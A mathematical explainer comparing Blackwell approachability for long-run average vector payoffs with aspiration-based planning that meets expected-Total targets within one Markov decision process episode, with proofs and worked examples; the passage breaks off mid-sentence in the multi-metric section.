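# Long-run average guarantees and single-episode targets: Blackwell approachability compared with aspiration-based planning

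## Two ways to promise that outcomes will land in a target set

Blackwell approachability and aspiration-based planning are mathematical theories about an agent that must bring an outcome, described by a list of numbers (a vector), into a set of acceptable vectors called the target set. Standard decision theory instead combines everything that matters into one number, which the agent maximizes. The outcome is defined differently in the two theories. In approachability, it is the average payoff over many rounds of play against an opponent who may do anything. In aspiration-based planning, it is the sum of all changes over one finite task, in an environment that behaves randomly but with probabilities the agent knows. The planner controls only the expected value of that sum.

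The older idea comes from the mathematician and statistician David Blackwell, who introduced repeated games with vector payoffs in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956). Aspiration-based planning is much newer. SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that do not maximize an objective function, has worked on agents with "aspirations" since 2023. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) presents a planner from that line of work that handles several quantities at once.

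Almost no published work compares the two. Dima and colleagues briefly discuss a related learning method by Miryoosefi and others, which looks for a policy whose expected reward vector lies in a convex set. That method guarantees a bound on the distance to the set that depends on the number of learning iterations, whereas the planner of Dima and colleagues meets its target after a fixed number of computational steps. Their discussion leaves out the opponent, so we have to compare the planner with Blackwell's guarantee from the definitions.

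### Acceptable values instead of a score

Dima and colleagues give the example of a shopping errand: buy ten oranges or apples, in any mix, for at most EUR 1 apiece. Three numbers describe how the errand went, namely the oranges bought (o), the apples bought (a) and the cost in euros (c). The target set is

{(o, a, c) : o ≥ 0, a ≥ 0, o + a = 10, c ≤ 10}.

With this target set, an eleventh orange counts as a failure, and a bill of EUR 6 is no better than a bill of EUR 9. The trade-offs are built into the shape of the set, in which each extra orange replaces an apple. The paper uses such targets partly because human preferences are hard to learn and hard to combine across several people, and partly for safety, because an agent that maximizes a slightly wrong score may reach a high value in a way nobody intended. Such targets can also arise inside a larger system, when the top level of a hierarchical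 planner picks a subtask and passes it down as a set of acceptable results.

The errand's target set is convex, which means that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its members. For example, it contains ten oranges for EUR 8, ten apples for EUR 6, and the halfway point, five of each for EUR 7. Requiring all oranges or all apples would make the set non-convex, because it would exclude the halfway point. Convexity matters to both theories because both take weighted averages, and a weighted average of points in a convex set stays in the set. Approachability averages over rounds, and the planner averages over the possible results of chance.

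For outcomes that miss the target, one needs a measure of how far off they are. Lee, Haghtalab and colleagues (2026), in *Blackwell Approachability and Gradient Equilibrium are Equivalent*, use the ordinary Euclidean distance from a point x to the nearest part of a set S, written

d(x, S) = inf { ‖x − s‖ : s in S }.

Five oranges and five apples for EUR 12 lie at distance 2 from the errand's target set, because the nearest acceptable outcome is the same fruit for EUR 10. Changing the units changes the distance (in cents it would be 200) but not which outcomes belong to the set.

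### An opponent, or an environment with known odds

In a repeated game, the agent and an opponent meet in rounds t = 1, 2, 3 and so on. In each round the agent picks an action i from a finite list, the opponent picks an action j from another, and the pair determines a payoff r(i, j), which is a vector with d components. The agent may also randomize. A mixed action p is a probability distribution over the agent's actions, such as "heads with probability ½", and its expected payoff against j is the weighted sum

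r(p, j) = Σ p(i) · r(i, j), over all actions i.

A strategy is a rule that turns the history of play into the next mixed action.

Some papers, including *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability* (2015), call the opponent "Nature", but this does not mean that the opponent is indifferent to the agent. The opponent need not follow any probability law and may remember every earlier round. It may even plan around the agent's strategy. Telgarsky (2011), in *Blackwell Approachability and Minimax Theory*, points out that a guarantee against all opponents includes those who already assume the strategy the agent is using. When the agent randomizes, such an opponent knows the probabilities but not the result of the current draw.

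The aspiration planner's world is a Markov decision process. This is a description of a task as a collection of states, in which taking action a in state s leads to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. Dima and colleagues assume finitely many states, a starting state s₀, some terminal states at which the task stops, and no way back to a state once the agent has left it. Every run therefore ends after a limited number of steps, and one such run is an episode. Each step changes the quantities of interest by a vector f(s, a, s′), which the paper calls the Delta. Buying one orange for 80 cents has the Delta (1, 0, 0.8). Adding up the Deltas of a whole episode gives the Total,

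τ = f(s₀, a₁, s₁) + f(s₁, a₂, s₂) + … , up to the terminal state.

A policy, π, is the agent's rule for choosing actions. It may randomize, and it may depend on what has happened so far.

This environment does not react to the agent's plans. If the shop runs out of apples on 30 percent of days, the planner knows that figure and can allow for it. An opponent, by contrast, could empty the shelf on the days when that does the most damage.

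A single mishap also affects a long-run average much less than it affects a Total. An overspend of EUR 5 in one round moves the average over 1,000 rounds by half a cent. In an episode, the same EUR 5 stays in the Total unless a later step makes up for it, which may not be possible.

### Three promises

Write r̄(T) for the average payoff over the first T rounds of a repeated game, that is, the sum of the T payoff vectors divided by T. A set S is approachable when the agent has a strategy that makes d(r̄(T), S) tend to zero as T grows, whatever the opponent does. The order of the clauses in this promise matters. For a game without randomness, Telgarsky puts them as follows: there is a strategy such that, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a round T₀ such that, for every opponent and every T ≥ T₀,

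d(r̄(T), S) ≤ ε.

T₀ is chosen before the opponent, so a single deadline holds against all opponents. Lee and colleagues require convergence against every sequence of opposing actions, which on its face lets the speed differ from one sequence to the next. The 2015 paper fixes the strategy together with a sequence of tolerances ε(T) that shrinks to zero. Approachability in the strict sense includes the common deadline, and this is the useful sense for a comparison with finite tasks.

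Randomness calls for one addition, since a long run of bad luck always has some probability. With σ for the agent's strategy and ω for the opponent's, the promise becomes

∃σ ∀ε > 0 ∃T₀ ∀ω : P( d(r̄(T), S) ≤ ε for all T ≥ T₀ ) ≥ 1 − ε.

With probability as close to one as desired, the realized average comes within any chosen tolerance of the set and stays there. The survey *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (Paxton, 2026) describes this as convergence "almost surely", which means with probability one. The guarantee holds against every opponent, but only from some sufficiently late round T₀ onward.

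Satisfaction in expectation is the aspiration planner's promise. The user supplies a convex target set S with flat sides (a polytope), called the aspiration set, and the planner looks for a policy π with

E[τ] ∈ S, where the expectation is over everything random in one episode under π.

Aspiration-based planning has no opponent, and the task fixes the horizon (the number of steps before play ends), so the guarantee doesn't rely on a long-run limit. The expected Total must lie exactly in the target set, not just near it. But this constrains only the average over chance outcomes, so a single episode can still miss the set. For example, a policy that buys twenty oranges for EUR 20 with probability ½, and otherwise buys nothing, has the expected Total (10, 0, 10). This is in the errand's target set, even though both possible shopping trips are failures.

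Realized satisfaction is the stronger demand that the Total which actually occurs lies in the set:

P( τ ∈ S ) = 1, or P( τ ∈ S ) ≥ 1 − δ for a stated δ.

This version covers every course the episode can take with positive probability, or all but a share δ of them. Most people probably have this version in mind when they hand someone a shopping list. The definitions of approachability and satisfaction in expectation do not include it.

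What Telgarsky calls a forcing game is a counterpart to realized satisfaction when the agent faces an opponent. The game has a single round, and the agent can force S if it has an action i whose payoff r(i, j) lies in S for every reply j. Few sets can be forced. Lee and colleagues turn to averages because it is difficult to succeed in one round. They note that once payoffs have two or more components, simple counterexamples show that the agent may be unable to bring the payoff into the target in a single step.

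In a small example game, the agent picks x and the opponent picks y, each either 0 or 1, and the payoff is the vector (x, y). The target set is the diagonal, where x = y. The agent cannot force this in one round, since the opponent can always pick the other number. Randomizing does not help. If the agent picks 1 with probability p, the expected payoff is (p, 0) or (p, 1), depending on y, and no single p puts both on the diagonal.

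Over many rounds, the agent can simply repeat the number the opponent named last. After T rounds, the sum of the agent's numbers and the sum of the opponent's numbers differ by at most 1, because all the terms cancel except the agent's first number and the opponent's last. The average payoff is then within 1/(√2 · T) of the diagonal against every opponent, so the effect of being one round late shrinks toward zero as T grows.

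### The coin-matching game

The differences between the three promises are clearer in a game whose payoff has only one component. The agent and the opponent simultaneously put down a coin each. The agent receives +1 if the coins match and −1 if they don't. The target set is {0}. The opponent may know the agent's probabilities and the whole history of play, but not which side the agent's coin will show in the current round.

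If the agent shows heads with probability p, its expected payoff is 2p − 1 against heads and 1 − 2p against tails. Both are zero only when p = ½, so a fair coin is the only mixed action that puts the expected payoff of a single round in the target whatever the opponent does. The realized payoff is still always +1 or −1, at distance 1 from the target. Even an agent that saw the opponent's coin first could only choose between +1 and −1, and could not obtain 0.

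The same round can serve as an episode of one step. Replace the opponent by a machine that shows heads with a known probability q, and the expected Total becomes

E[τ] = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

If the machine is fair, the second factor is zero and every policy satisfies the target in expectation, including always showing heads. If q = 0.9, the second factor is 0.8 and only p = ½ satisfies the target in expectation. Knowing the probabilities can therefore give the agent choices it would not have against an opponent. It does not help the agent meet the target in a realized outcome, which has probability zero for every p and q.

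If the agent tosses a fair coin in every round of the repeated game, each payoff is +1 or −1 with equal probability, regardless of what happened in earlier rounds or what the opponent shows. The average payoff then tends to 0 with probability one, although the payoff is never 0 in any single round.

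## Blackwell's guarantee for long-run averages

The coin-matching game and the diagonal game are simple enough that a strategy is easy to find. With more actions and more payoff components, it is rarely obvious whether the agent can bring its average payoff to a given set. Blackwell's theorem shows how to determine this for any target set that is convex and closed (a closed set includes its own boundary). It also provides a strategy that works whenever any strategy does.

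To the promise about the realized average, with its one deadline T₀ for all opponents, Perchet (2018), in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences*, adds a bound on the expected distance:

E[ d(r̄(T), S) ] ≤ ε for all T ≥ T₀.

This bound follows from the guarantee about the realized average, though it may hold only from a later round. It is still stronger than approachability in expectation, which requires only the expected average to come close to the set.

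The opponent may try to keep the average payoff away from a set S. S is excludable if, for some δ > 0, the opponent can approach the set of all points at distance δ or more from S. Suppose the agent in the coin-matching game wants an average payoff of at least 0.2. An opponent who tosses a fair coin every round brings the average to 0 whatever the agent does. Since 0 is at distance 0.2 from the target, the opponent can exclude the target.

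### Two conditions that decide the question

A half-space is everything on one side of a flat boundary, which is a line in two dimensions and a hyperplane in general. In symbols it is the set of points z with ⟨u, z⟩ ≤ c, where u is a vector pointing out of the half-space and ⟨u, z⟩ is the inner product, the sum of u₁z₁, u₂z₂ and so on. For a given direction u, the tightest half-space that contains S has

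c = h(u) = sup { ⟨u, s⟩ : s in S }.

Blackwell's half-space condition requires that for every direction u the agent has a mixed action p with

⟨u, r(p, j)⟩ ≤ h(u) for every opposing action j.

The agent may use a different p for each direction. Within one direction, the vector payoff reduces to a single number, so each check concerns an ordinary game with one score.

The dual condition requires that, for every mixed action q of the opponent, the agent has a reply p whose expected payoff r(p, q) lies in S. Blackwell's theorem states that a closed convex set is approachable if and only if it meets the half-space condition, or equivalently the dual condition.

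The diagonal game, with payoff (x, y) and target x = y, meets both conditions. If the opponent picks 1 with probability q, the agent can do the same, and the expected payoff (q, q) is on the diagonal. The tightest half-spaces containing the diagonal are x − y ≤ 0 and y − x ≤ 0. Whatever the opponent does, picking 0 keeps the payoff in the first and picking 1 keeps it in the second, but no single action guarantees both.

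Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan (2010), in *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent*, give a short proof that the two conditions agree. Assume the dual condition and fix a direction u. Against any q, the agent has a reply that keeps the score ⟨u, r(p, q)⟩ at or below h(u). Von Neumann's minimax theorem, which applies to games with a single score, says that the agent loses nothing by committing to its mixed action before the opponent does:

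min over p of max over q of ⟨u, r(p, q)⟩ = max over q of min over p of ⟨u, r(p, q)⟩ ≤ h(u).

The p that attains the minimum on the left is the action the half-space condition asks for.

Conversely, suppose the opponent has a mixed action q₀ against which no mixed action p of the agent gives a payoff r(p, q₀) in S. The set of payoffs the agent can get against q₀ is closed, bounded, convex and disjoint from S, so a hyperplane separates it from S. The half-space on S's side of the hyperplane contains S, but no action of the agent gives a payoff in that half-space against q₀, so the half-space condition fails.

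The same q₀ lets the opponent exclude the target. If the opponent plays q₀ every round, then by the law of large numbers the average payoff approaches the set of payoffs r(p, q₀), all of which lie at least some distance δ > 0 from S. A closed convex set is therefore always either approachable or excludable. When the payoff is a single number, the minimax theorem shows that if there is a reply to each q, there is also one action that works against every q. With vector payoffs, this inference fails for a single round, where the dual condition alone guarantees nothing, but Blackwell's theorem recovers it for long-run averages.

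The dual condition no longer suffices for sets that are not convex. Perchet reports Spinat's result that a closed set is approachable exactly when it contains a subset satisfying a version of the half-space condition stated for nearest points. For a weaker notion of approachability, Vieille's *Weak Approachability* proves that every set, convex or not, is either weakly approachable or weakly excludable.

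### The strategy

Blackwell's strategy begins with an arbitrary action. After each round t it goes through the following steps:

1. Compute the running average r̄(t).
2. If the average lies in S, play any action in the next round.
3. Otherwise, find the point π(t) of S that is nearest to r̄(t). This point is the projection of the average on S.
4. Take the direction u(t) = r̄(t) − π(t), which points from the set to the average.
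5. Play a mixed action p for which ⟨u(t), r(p, j) − π(t)⟩ ≤ 0 for every opposing action j.

Because S is convex, the hyperplane through π(t) perpendicular to u(t) has all of S on one side and the average on the other. The half-space condition guarantees that an action for the last step exists. This action only has to put the expected payoff on the same side of the hyperplane as S, whatever the opponent does. It does not have to put the next payoff in S, which may be impossible.

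The agent finds the action by solving a game with the single score ⟨u(t), r(p, j)⟩, which is a linear program when there are finitely many actions. The agent needs to remember only the current average payoff and the number of rounds played. It doesn't need to see the opponent's actions, as long as it sees the payoffs.

The number of available actions can still make the calculation hard, for example when each action is a route through a large network. Garber and Massalha (2025), in *Blackwell's Approachability with Approximation Algorithms*, study agents that can optimize only approximately over such sets. They assume that losses are non-negative and that smaller losses are never worse. If the agent's approximation algorithm returns actions whose loss is at most α times the minimum, the agent can still approach an enlarged target. This target contains the original set scaled by α, plus every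 loss vector that is at least as good in each component as some vector in the scaled set.

Checking the theorem's condition beforehand can be harder than following the strategy. Perchet cites a proof by Mannor and Tsitsiklis that deciding whether a convex set is approachable is NP-hard, even when the set is the single point 0. This means that nobody knows a fast general method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. The agent can still run a version of the strategy without knowing whether the set is approachable. In the last step, it plays the action with the smallest worst-case score. Let δ be the largest distance from S that the opponent can enforce with a fixed mixed action when the agent replies as well as possible. In the long run, the agent brings its average to within δ of S, without having to compute δ. For the unreachable target of at least 0.2 in the coin-matching game,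 the agent tosses a fair coin, and its average settles at 0.

### Why the distance shrinks

Suppose that no payoff vector is longer than L, and write D(t) for the distance d(r̄(t), S). Perchet's proof starts from the way an average changes when one more payoff r(t+1) comes in:

r̄(t+1) − π(t) = [ t·(r̄(t) − π(t)) + (r(t+1) − π(t)) ] / (t + 1).

The old projection π(t) belongs to S but need not be the nearest point to the new average, so D(t+1) is at most the length of this vector. Squaring, expanding and multiplying by (t + 1)² gives

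(t+1)² D(t+1)² ≤ t² D(t)² + 2t ⟨u(t), r(t+1) − π(t)⟩ + ‖r(t+1) − π(t)‖².

The strategy makes the expected value of the middle term zero or negative, given everything that has happened so far. For the last term, the agent may discard any part of S that no average payoff could reach, which does not affect whether the set is approachable. The projection π(t) then also has length at most L, and the last term is at most (2L)² = 4L². Taking expectations,

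(t+1)² E[D(t+1)²] ≤ t² E[D(t)²] + 4L².

After one round, D(1)² is at most 4L². Each later round adds at most another 4L² to the right-hand side, so by induction T² E[D(T)²] ≤ 4L²T. Dividing by T² and using the fact that a mean never exceeds the root of the mean square, we get

E[D(T)²] ≤ 4L²/T and E[D(T)] ≤ 2L/√T.

As in Pythagoras's theorem, a step at right angles to the current error adds its squared length to the square of the error, so the error grows more slowly than it would if each step pointed straight outwards. The accumulated error t·D(t) therefore grows like √t, and the average error D(t) is of order 1/√t.

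Lee and colleagues state the bound 2L/√T without an expectation, for every fixed sequence of opposing actions, because their agent always picks actions whose payoffs lie in the required half-space. If the agent uses mixed actions, this version of the bound applies to the average of the expected payoffs r(p, j). Shimkin, in *An Online Convex Optimization Approach to Blackwell's Approachability*, notes that the agent's random draws then make the realized average differ from the average of expected payoffs by an amount of order 1/√T.

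The bound on expected distance does not yet show that the realized average stays close once it has come close. Perchet's argument for this uses the same inequality. In round t + 1, the squared distance can rise in expectation by at most 4L²/(t + 1)², and all such rises after round T add up to no more than 4L²/T. Adding the rises still to come to the current squared distance produces a quantity that never increases in expectation (a supermartingale). At round T its expectation is at most 8L²/T. Doob's inequality limits the chance that a non-negative quantity of this kind ever climbs to a given level, and the result is

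P( D(m) ≥ η for some m ≥ T ) ≤ 8L²/(η²T).

With η = ε, the right-hand side drops to ε at T = 8L²/ε³. This deadline does not depend on the opponent.

For convex sets, Perchet has a much sharper bound:

P( D(m) ≥ η + 2L/√m for some m ≥ T ) ≤ 4 exp( −η²T/(32L²) ).

For L = 1, η = 0.1 and T = 80,000, the earlier bound gives at most a 1 percent chance of a later deviation of 0.1 or more. The exponential bound gives a chance of less than one in ten billion, but with a slightly larger tolerance of about 0.107.

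No order of convergence faster than 1/√T holds for all games. In the coin-matching game with a fair coin, the average of T independent payoffs of +1 or −1 has an expected square of 1/T, so its root-mean-square size is 1/√T. Some games allow faster convergence, such as the diagonal game, where the error is of order 1/T. For target sets with a smooth boundary, Shimkin proves that Blackwell's strategy brings the smoothed average to the set at a rate of order (log T)/T.

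### Guessing bits

In a slightly richer game, the agent guesses a bit, 0 or 1, while the opponent chooses the actual bit. No strategy can guarantee fewer than half the guesses wrong, since the opponent may toss a fair coin. The agent can instead try to do as well as the better of two fixed rules, "always 0" and "always 1". Its payoff is a vector of regrets, one for each rule. Each regret is the agent's number of mistakes in the round (0 or 1) minus that rule's number of mistakes:

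| | Bit is 0 | Bit is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guess 0 | (0, −1) | (0, 1) |
| Guess 1 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

The target is the non-positive quadrant, the set of vectors with no positive component. If the average payoff lies there, the agent has made no more mistakes than either rule.

The dual condition holds because an agent that knows which bit is more likely can guess that bit, and its expected number of mistakes is then no higher than either rule's. But the agent does not know the opponent's probabilities, so it needs the half-space condition to find out how to play.

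To project an average on the quadrant, replace its positive components by zero. The direction (u₁, u₂) therefore consists of the positive parts of the two average regrets. Suppose at least one of them is positive and the agent guesses 0 with probability p. The expected payoff is (1 − p, −p) if the bit is 0 and (p − 1, p) if it is 1. The inner products with the direction are

u₁(1 − p) − u₂p for bit 0, and −[u₁(1 − p) − u₂p] for bit 1.

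One is the negative of the other, so both can be zero or less only if both are exactly zero. Solving for p gives

p = u₁ / (u₁ + u₂).

The agent guesses 0 more often when its regret against "always 0" is larger. If neither average regret is positive, the average is already in the target, so the agent can make any guess.

Suppose that in round 1 the agent, with no history, guesses 0 and the opponent shows 1. The payoff is (0, 1), so the average is also (0, 1), at distance 1 from the target. The formula then gives p = 0, so the agent guesses 1 in round 2. The opponent shows 0, the payoff is (1, 0), and the average becomes (0.5, 0.5). The distance has fallen to about 0.71 even though the agent has been wrong twice, because each fixed rule has also been wrong once. In round 3, p = 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = ½, so the agent tosses a fair coin.

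If the opponent shows 0 in round 3, a guess of 0 brings the average to (1/3, 0) and a guess of 1 brings it to (2/3, 1/3). The squared distances are 1/9 and 5/9, with a mean of 1/3. If the opponent shows 1, the two components swap and the mean is the same. The expected squared distance after rounds 1, 2 and 3 is exactly 1, 1/2 and 1/3, respectively.

In later rounds it never exceeds 1/T, by the proof above with two changes. First, every payoff in the table has length 1. Second, negative components can be reset to zero before the next payoff arrives, since this never makes the new distance smaller. After 10,000 rounds, the agent has therefore made, in expectation, at most 100 more mistakes than the better rule, or 0.01 per round.

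Lerche (2013), in *The Blackwell Prediction for 0−1 Sequences and a Generalization*, studies the same prediction problem for infinite bit sequences that need not be random, and presents Blackwell's algorithm as a method that predicts well for every such sequence. The corresponding rule for more than two actions, called regret matching, plays each action in proportion to its positive regret. Farina (2021), in *Predictive Blackwell approachability*, describes how to derive regret matching from a suitable approachability game.

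### What the proof relies on

The proof uses bounded payoffs, the same game in every round, and equal weight on every round.

Bounded payoffs limit the size of the last term of the expansion. Perchet relaxes this assumption by letting payoffs grow over time, provided that the expected squared length of each round's payoff, divided by the square of the round number and summed over all rounds, stays below a fixed finite bound whatever the opponent does. The strong law of large numbers has a condition of the same form, and Perchet describes approachability as a generalization of that law.

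Because the players face the same game every round, the half-space condition applies to the same payoff table whatever the current average, and a suitable action is always available. Small errors in the last step of the strategy do not affect the long-run guarantee if they shrink to zero over time. Losing access to the required action would be more serious, and this can happen in games with state, where one action changes the payoffs available later.

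Equal weight means that a new round moves the average by a share of only 1/(t + 1). For weights w₁, w₂, … fixed independently of the actions, Perchet generalizes the bound to

E[D(T)] ≤ 2L · √(w₁² + … + w_T²) / (w₁ + … + w_T).

If the weight of round t grows like t or t², the bound still shrinks at the rate 1/√T. But if each round of the coin-matching game counts three times as much as the previous one, the latest payoff outweighs all earlier ones combined, and the weighted average never comes within 1/3 of zero.

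The agent must also use its whole history to choose its actions. An adaptation of Blackwell's strategy that uses only the average of the last M payoffs can fail in the bit-guessing game. Perchet describes how an opponent can lead it into a cycle of four blocks, each about M/2 rounds long, with payoffs (0, −1), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (1, 0). At some points in every cycle, the average over the last M rounds is close to (½, −½), which is ½ away from the target. The average over the whole game still tends to (0, 0), which is in the target.

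### Regret, calibration and gradient equilibrium

Researchers have shown that several other long-run guarantees can be restated as approachability. The bit-guessing game is a small case of regret minimization, in which an agent tries to do nearly as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. Blackwell pointed out that approachability yields methods for minimizing regret. Abernethy and colleagues proved that, conversely, any method with low regret for linear losses can be used to build an approachability strategy.

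Shimkin gives a simpler version of this construction, based on the formula

d(r̄(T), S) = max { ⟨u, r̄(T)⟩ − h(u) : ‖u‖ ≤ 1 }.

A low-regret algorithm proposes a direction u(t) before each round, and the agent answers with the action that the half-space condition supplies for that direction. Write r(t) for the payoff averaged over the agent's mixed action. The action ensures that ⟨u(t), r(t)⟩ − h(u(t)) is never positive. The algorithm, for its part, tries to make the sum of these terms large, and guarantees that the sum falls short of the best fixed direction by at most its regret R(T). By the formula, the best fixed direction would have scored T · d(r̄(T), S). Therefore

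T · d(r̄(T), S) − R(T) ≤ 0, or d(r̄(T), S) ≤ R(T)/T.

Any algorithm whose regret grows more slowly than T makes the average approach the set. If the algorithm always proposes the direction that would have been best so far, the result is Blackwell's original strategy.

This equivalence does not preserve the best achievable speed of convergence. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2024) presents games in which the agent can keep its average exactly in the target, but cannot avoid positive regret in the regret problem that the construction of Abernethy and colleagues produces. To preserve speeds, the paper uses a broader notion called improper φ-regret, which compares the agent's actions with transformed versions of them. These transformed versions may be points that the agent could not have played.

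A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance of rain, and likewise for every other forecast. To express calibration as an approachability problem, Abernethy and colleagues restrict the forecasts to 0, 1/m, 2/m and so on up to 1, and give the payoff vector one component for each. On a day with forecast i/m, component i is the outcome (1 for rain, 0 for no rain) minus i/m, and the other components are zero. The target is the set of vectors whose components have absolute values adding up to at most 1/(2m). The dual condition holds here too, because a forecaster who knew the true probability could announce the nearest allowed forecast and be off by at most 1/(2m).

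The forecaster has to randomize, because an opponent who knows each forecast in advance could make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50 percent and keep it sunny otherwise. The algorithm in Foster's *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* randomizes only between two forecasts that are very close together, so the opponent is unsure of at most the last digit.

Perchet shows that calibrated forecasts can in turn produce an approachability strategy for convex sets. The dual condition suggests how this can work. The agent forecasts the opponent's mixed action q and plays a reply p with r(p, q) in S. Calibration keeps the opponent's actual frequencies close to q over the rounds with that forecast, so the average payoff for those rounds is close to S. Because S is convex, the average over all rounds is also close to S. Lee and colleagues caution that known reductions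 of this kind can be computationally inefficient.

Lee and colleagues added gradient equilibrium to the list in 2026. The agent chooses a number or vector θ(t) each round and then learns a loss function. It aims to make the gradients (slopes) of the losses at the chosen points average out to zero. If the loss is half the squared error of a forecast, its gradient is the forecast minus the outcome, so the agent aims for forecasts that are neither too high nor too low on average. Taking the negative gradient as the payoff and {0} as the target turns this into an approachability problem. Lee and colleagues also prove the converse, and neither conversion worsens the order of the error rate. The equivalence applies to problems and algorithms, so a particular sequence of decisions can reach gradient equilibrium while its average regret stays above zero.

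## How an aspiration planner meets a target within one episode

Blackwell's strategy relies on later rounds to dilute earlier errors. A planner with a single episode cannot do that, but before the episode begins, it can use the known transition probabilities to compute which expected Totals it can achieve from each state. During the episode, it chooses actions that keep its target achievable.

*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) collects posts from the SatisfIA project. One post, by Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, presents a planner meant to make the expected Total of a single evaluation metric equal a given number. Dima and colleagues present the version for several metrics and for aspiration sets.

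The ban on returning to earlier states applies to both planners, but it excludes fewer tasks than it seems to. If a state's description includes the time, the same place at a later time is a different state, so the agent can return to a place as often as the task allows.

An evaluation metric, such as a household's stock of apples or the global mean temperature, differs from a reward in that more of it need not be better. SatisfIA gives the example of a climate-managing system whose task is to keep warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP, instead of maximizing some function of the two. Such a system also differs from a satisficer, which accepts any result above a threshold. A maximizer counts as a satisficer because it meets every achievable threshold, but it would miss a target of exactly 2.5 apples in expectation if it could get six.

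### One metric

Write V⁻(s) and V⁺(s) for the smallest and largest expected future Total that any policy can produce from state s. Q⁻(s, a) and Q⁺(s, a) are the same quantities when the agent's next action is a. The future Total counts only the Deltas still to come, so V⁻ and V⁺ are both zero at a terminal state. The planner works backwards from there (backward induction):

Q⁻(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ f(s, a, s′) + V⁻(s′) ], over all next states s′,

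V⁻(s) = min over a of Q⁻(s, a).

Replacing V⁻ with V⁺ and the minimum with the maximum gives the formulas for Q⁺ and V⁺. The feasibility set of state s is the interval from V⁻(s) to V⁺(s), and the feasibility set of action a in state s is the interval from Q⁻(s, a) to Q⁺(s, a).

An expected Total of e is achievable exactly when e lies in the starting state's interval. No policy can get outside the interval, and an agent could reach any point inside it by randomizing once between the maximizing and the minimizing policy. The planner reaches the same expectation with less extreme behaviour where it can. In each state s it has an aspiration e(s), the expected future Total it aims for, and goes through the following steps:

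1. For each action a, set an aspiration e(s, a) by clipping e(s) to the action's interval. This means keeping e(s) if it lies in the interval and taking the nearer endpoint otherwise.
2. Pick an under-achieving action a₋ with e(s, a₋) ≤ e(s) and an over-achieving action a₊ with e(s, a₊) ≥ e(s).
3. Take a₊ with probability p = [e(s) − e(s, a₋)] / [e(s, a₊) − e(s, a₋)], and a₋ otherwise. If both aspirations equal e(s), any p will do.
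4. For the chosen action a, compute the relative position of its aspiration in its interval, λ = [e(s, a) − Q⁻(s, a)] / [Q⁺(s, a) − Q⁻(s, a)].
5. Observe the next state s′ and put the new aspiration at the same relative position in that state's interval: e(s′) = V⁻(s′) + λ · [V⁺(s′) − V⁻(s′)].

Suitable actions for step 2 always exist. The interval of the action with the highest Q⁺ reaches up to V⁺(s), so clipping cannot lower that action's aspiration below e(s). Likewise, clipping cannot raise the aspiration of the action with the lowest Q⁻ above e(s). If an action's interval is a single point, the interval of every state it can lead to is also a single point, so the value of λ does not matter.

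The planner comes with a theorem. If the transition probabilities are correct and e(s₀) lies in the starting state's interval, then E[τ] = e(s₀).

The proof is an induction that starts at the terminal states, where the aspiration and the future Total are both zero. Now take an earlier state s, and suppose that from every possible next state s′ the expected future Total equals e(s′). Then the expected future Total after action a is

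Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ f(s, a, s′) + e(s′) ] = (1 − λ) · Q⁻(s, a) + λ · Q⁺(s, a) = e(s, a).

The first equality holds because the agent uses the same λ for every next state, so λ comes out of the sum. The second is the definition of λ. Averaging over the two candidate actions gives

(1 − p) · e(s, a₋) + p · e(s, a₊) = e(s),

by the choice of p. The claim therefore holds for s as well, and by repetition for s₀.

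### One trip to the market

Suppose an agent at home should bring back 2.5 apples in expectation. The agent can stay at home, walk to the market, or take the bus. Walking always gets it there before closing time, but the bus does so only with probability 2/3. If the bus is late, the agent returns with nothing. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the agent buys one or two packs if it gets there in time.

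At the market, the interval runs from 3 to 6. Working backwards gives the intervals at home:

| Action | Feasible expected Totals | Aspiration after clipping 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the agent picks staying at home as the under-achieving action and walking as the over-achieving one. It then walks and buys one pack with probability p = 2.5/3 = 5/6, and otherwise stays at home, so it gets 5/6 · 3 = 2.5 apples on average.

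If the agent picks the bus instead of walking, then p = 1, because the bus can meet the aspiration without a counterweight. The aspiration of 2.5 lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so λ = 1/4. The new aspiration is therefore a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75, if the bus arrives in time, and 0 if it fails. At the market, the agent buys two packs with probability 1/4 and one pack otherwise. Over the whole trip, it brings home 0, 3 or 6 apples with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, so the mean is again 2.5.

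The aspiration rises to 3.75 at the market to make up for the trips on which the bus fails. An agent that only subtracted the apples received so far from its aspiration would reach the market with an aspiration of 2.5, buy one pack, and average only 2/3 · 3 = 2 apples. When the next state is certain, subtraction gives the same result as step 5.

When the aspiration is 3.5, the intervals for walking and the bus both contain the target, so the agent may choose either. Its aspiration at the market is 3.5 after walking and 5.25 after a successful bus ride.

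Clipping in step 1 also avoids unnecessary randomness. Suppose an agent can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and should end up with one. One apple in total is still feasible whatever it does on the first day, so both actions keep the aspiration of 1. The agent then does the opposite on the second day and always ends up with one apple. If it instead rescaled the aspiration from the state's interval to each action's interval, buying nothing would get an aspiration of 0.5 and buying an apple would get 1.5. The agent would then buy an apple with probability 0.5 on each day, and half the time it would end up with zero or two apples.

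### Several metrics

With d metrics, the feasibility sets contain vectors. Dima and colleagues define V(s) as the set of all expected future Totals that some policy can produce from s, and Q(s, a) as the same set when the next action is a. For terminal states V(s) = {0}, and for all others

Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ f(s, a, s′) + V(s′) ],

V(s) = all weighted averages of points from the sets Q(s, a), over all actions a.

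The sum of two sets is the set of all sums of one member from each. All the feasibility sets are convex polytopes.

The agent now carries an aspiration set 𝓔 from state to state. It gives each action a its own aspiration set 𝓔(a) inside Q(s, a), and chooses action probabilities such that

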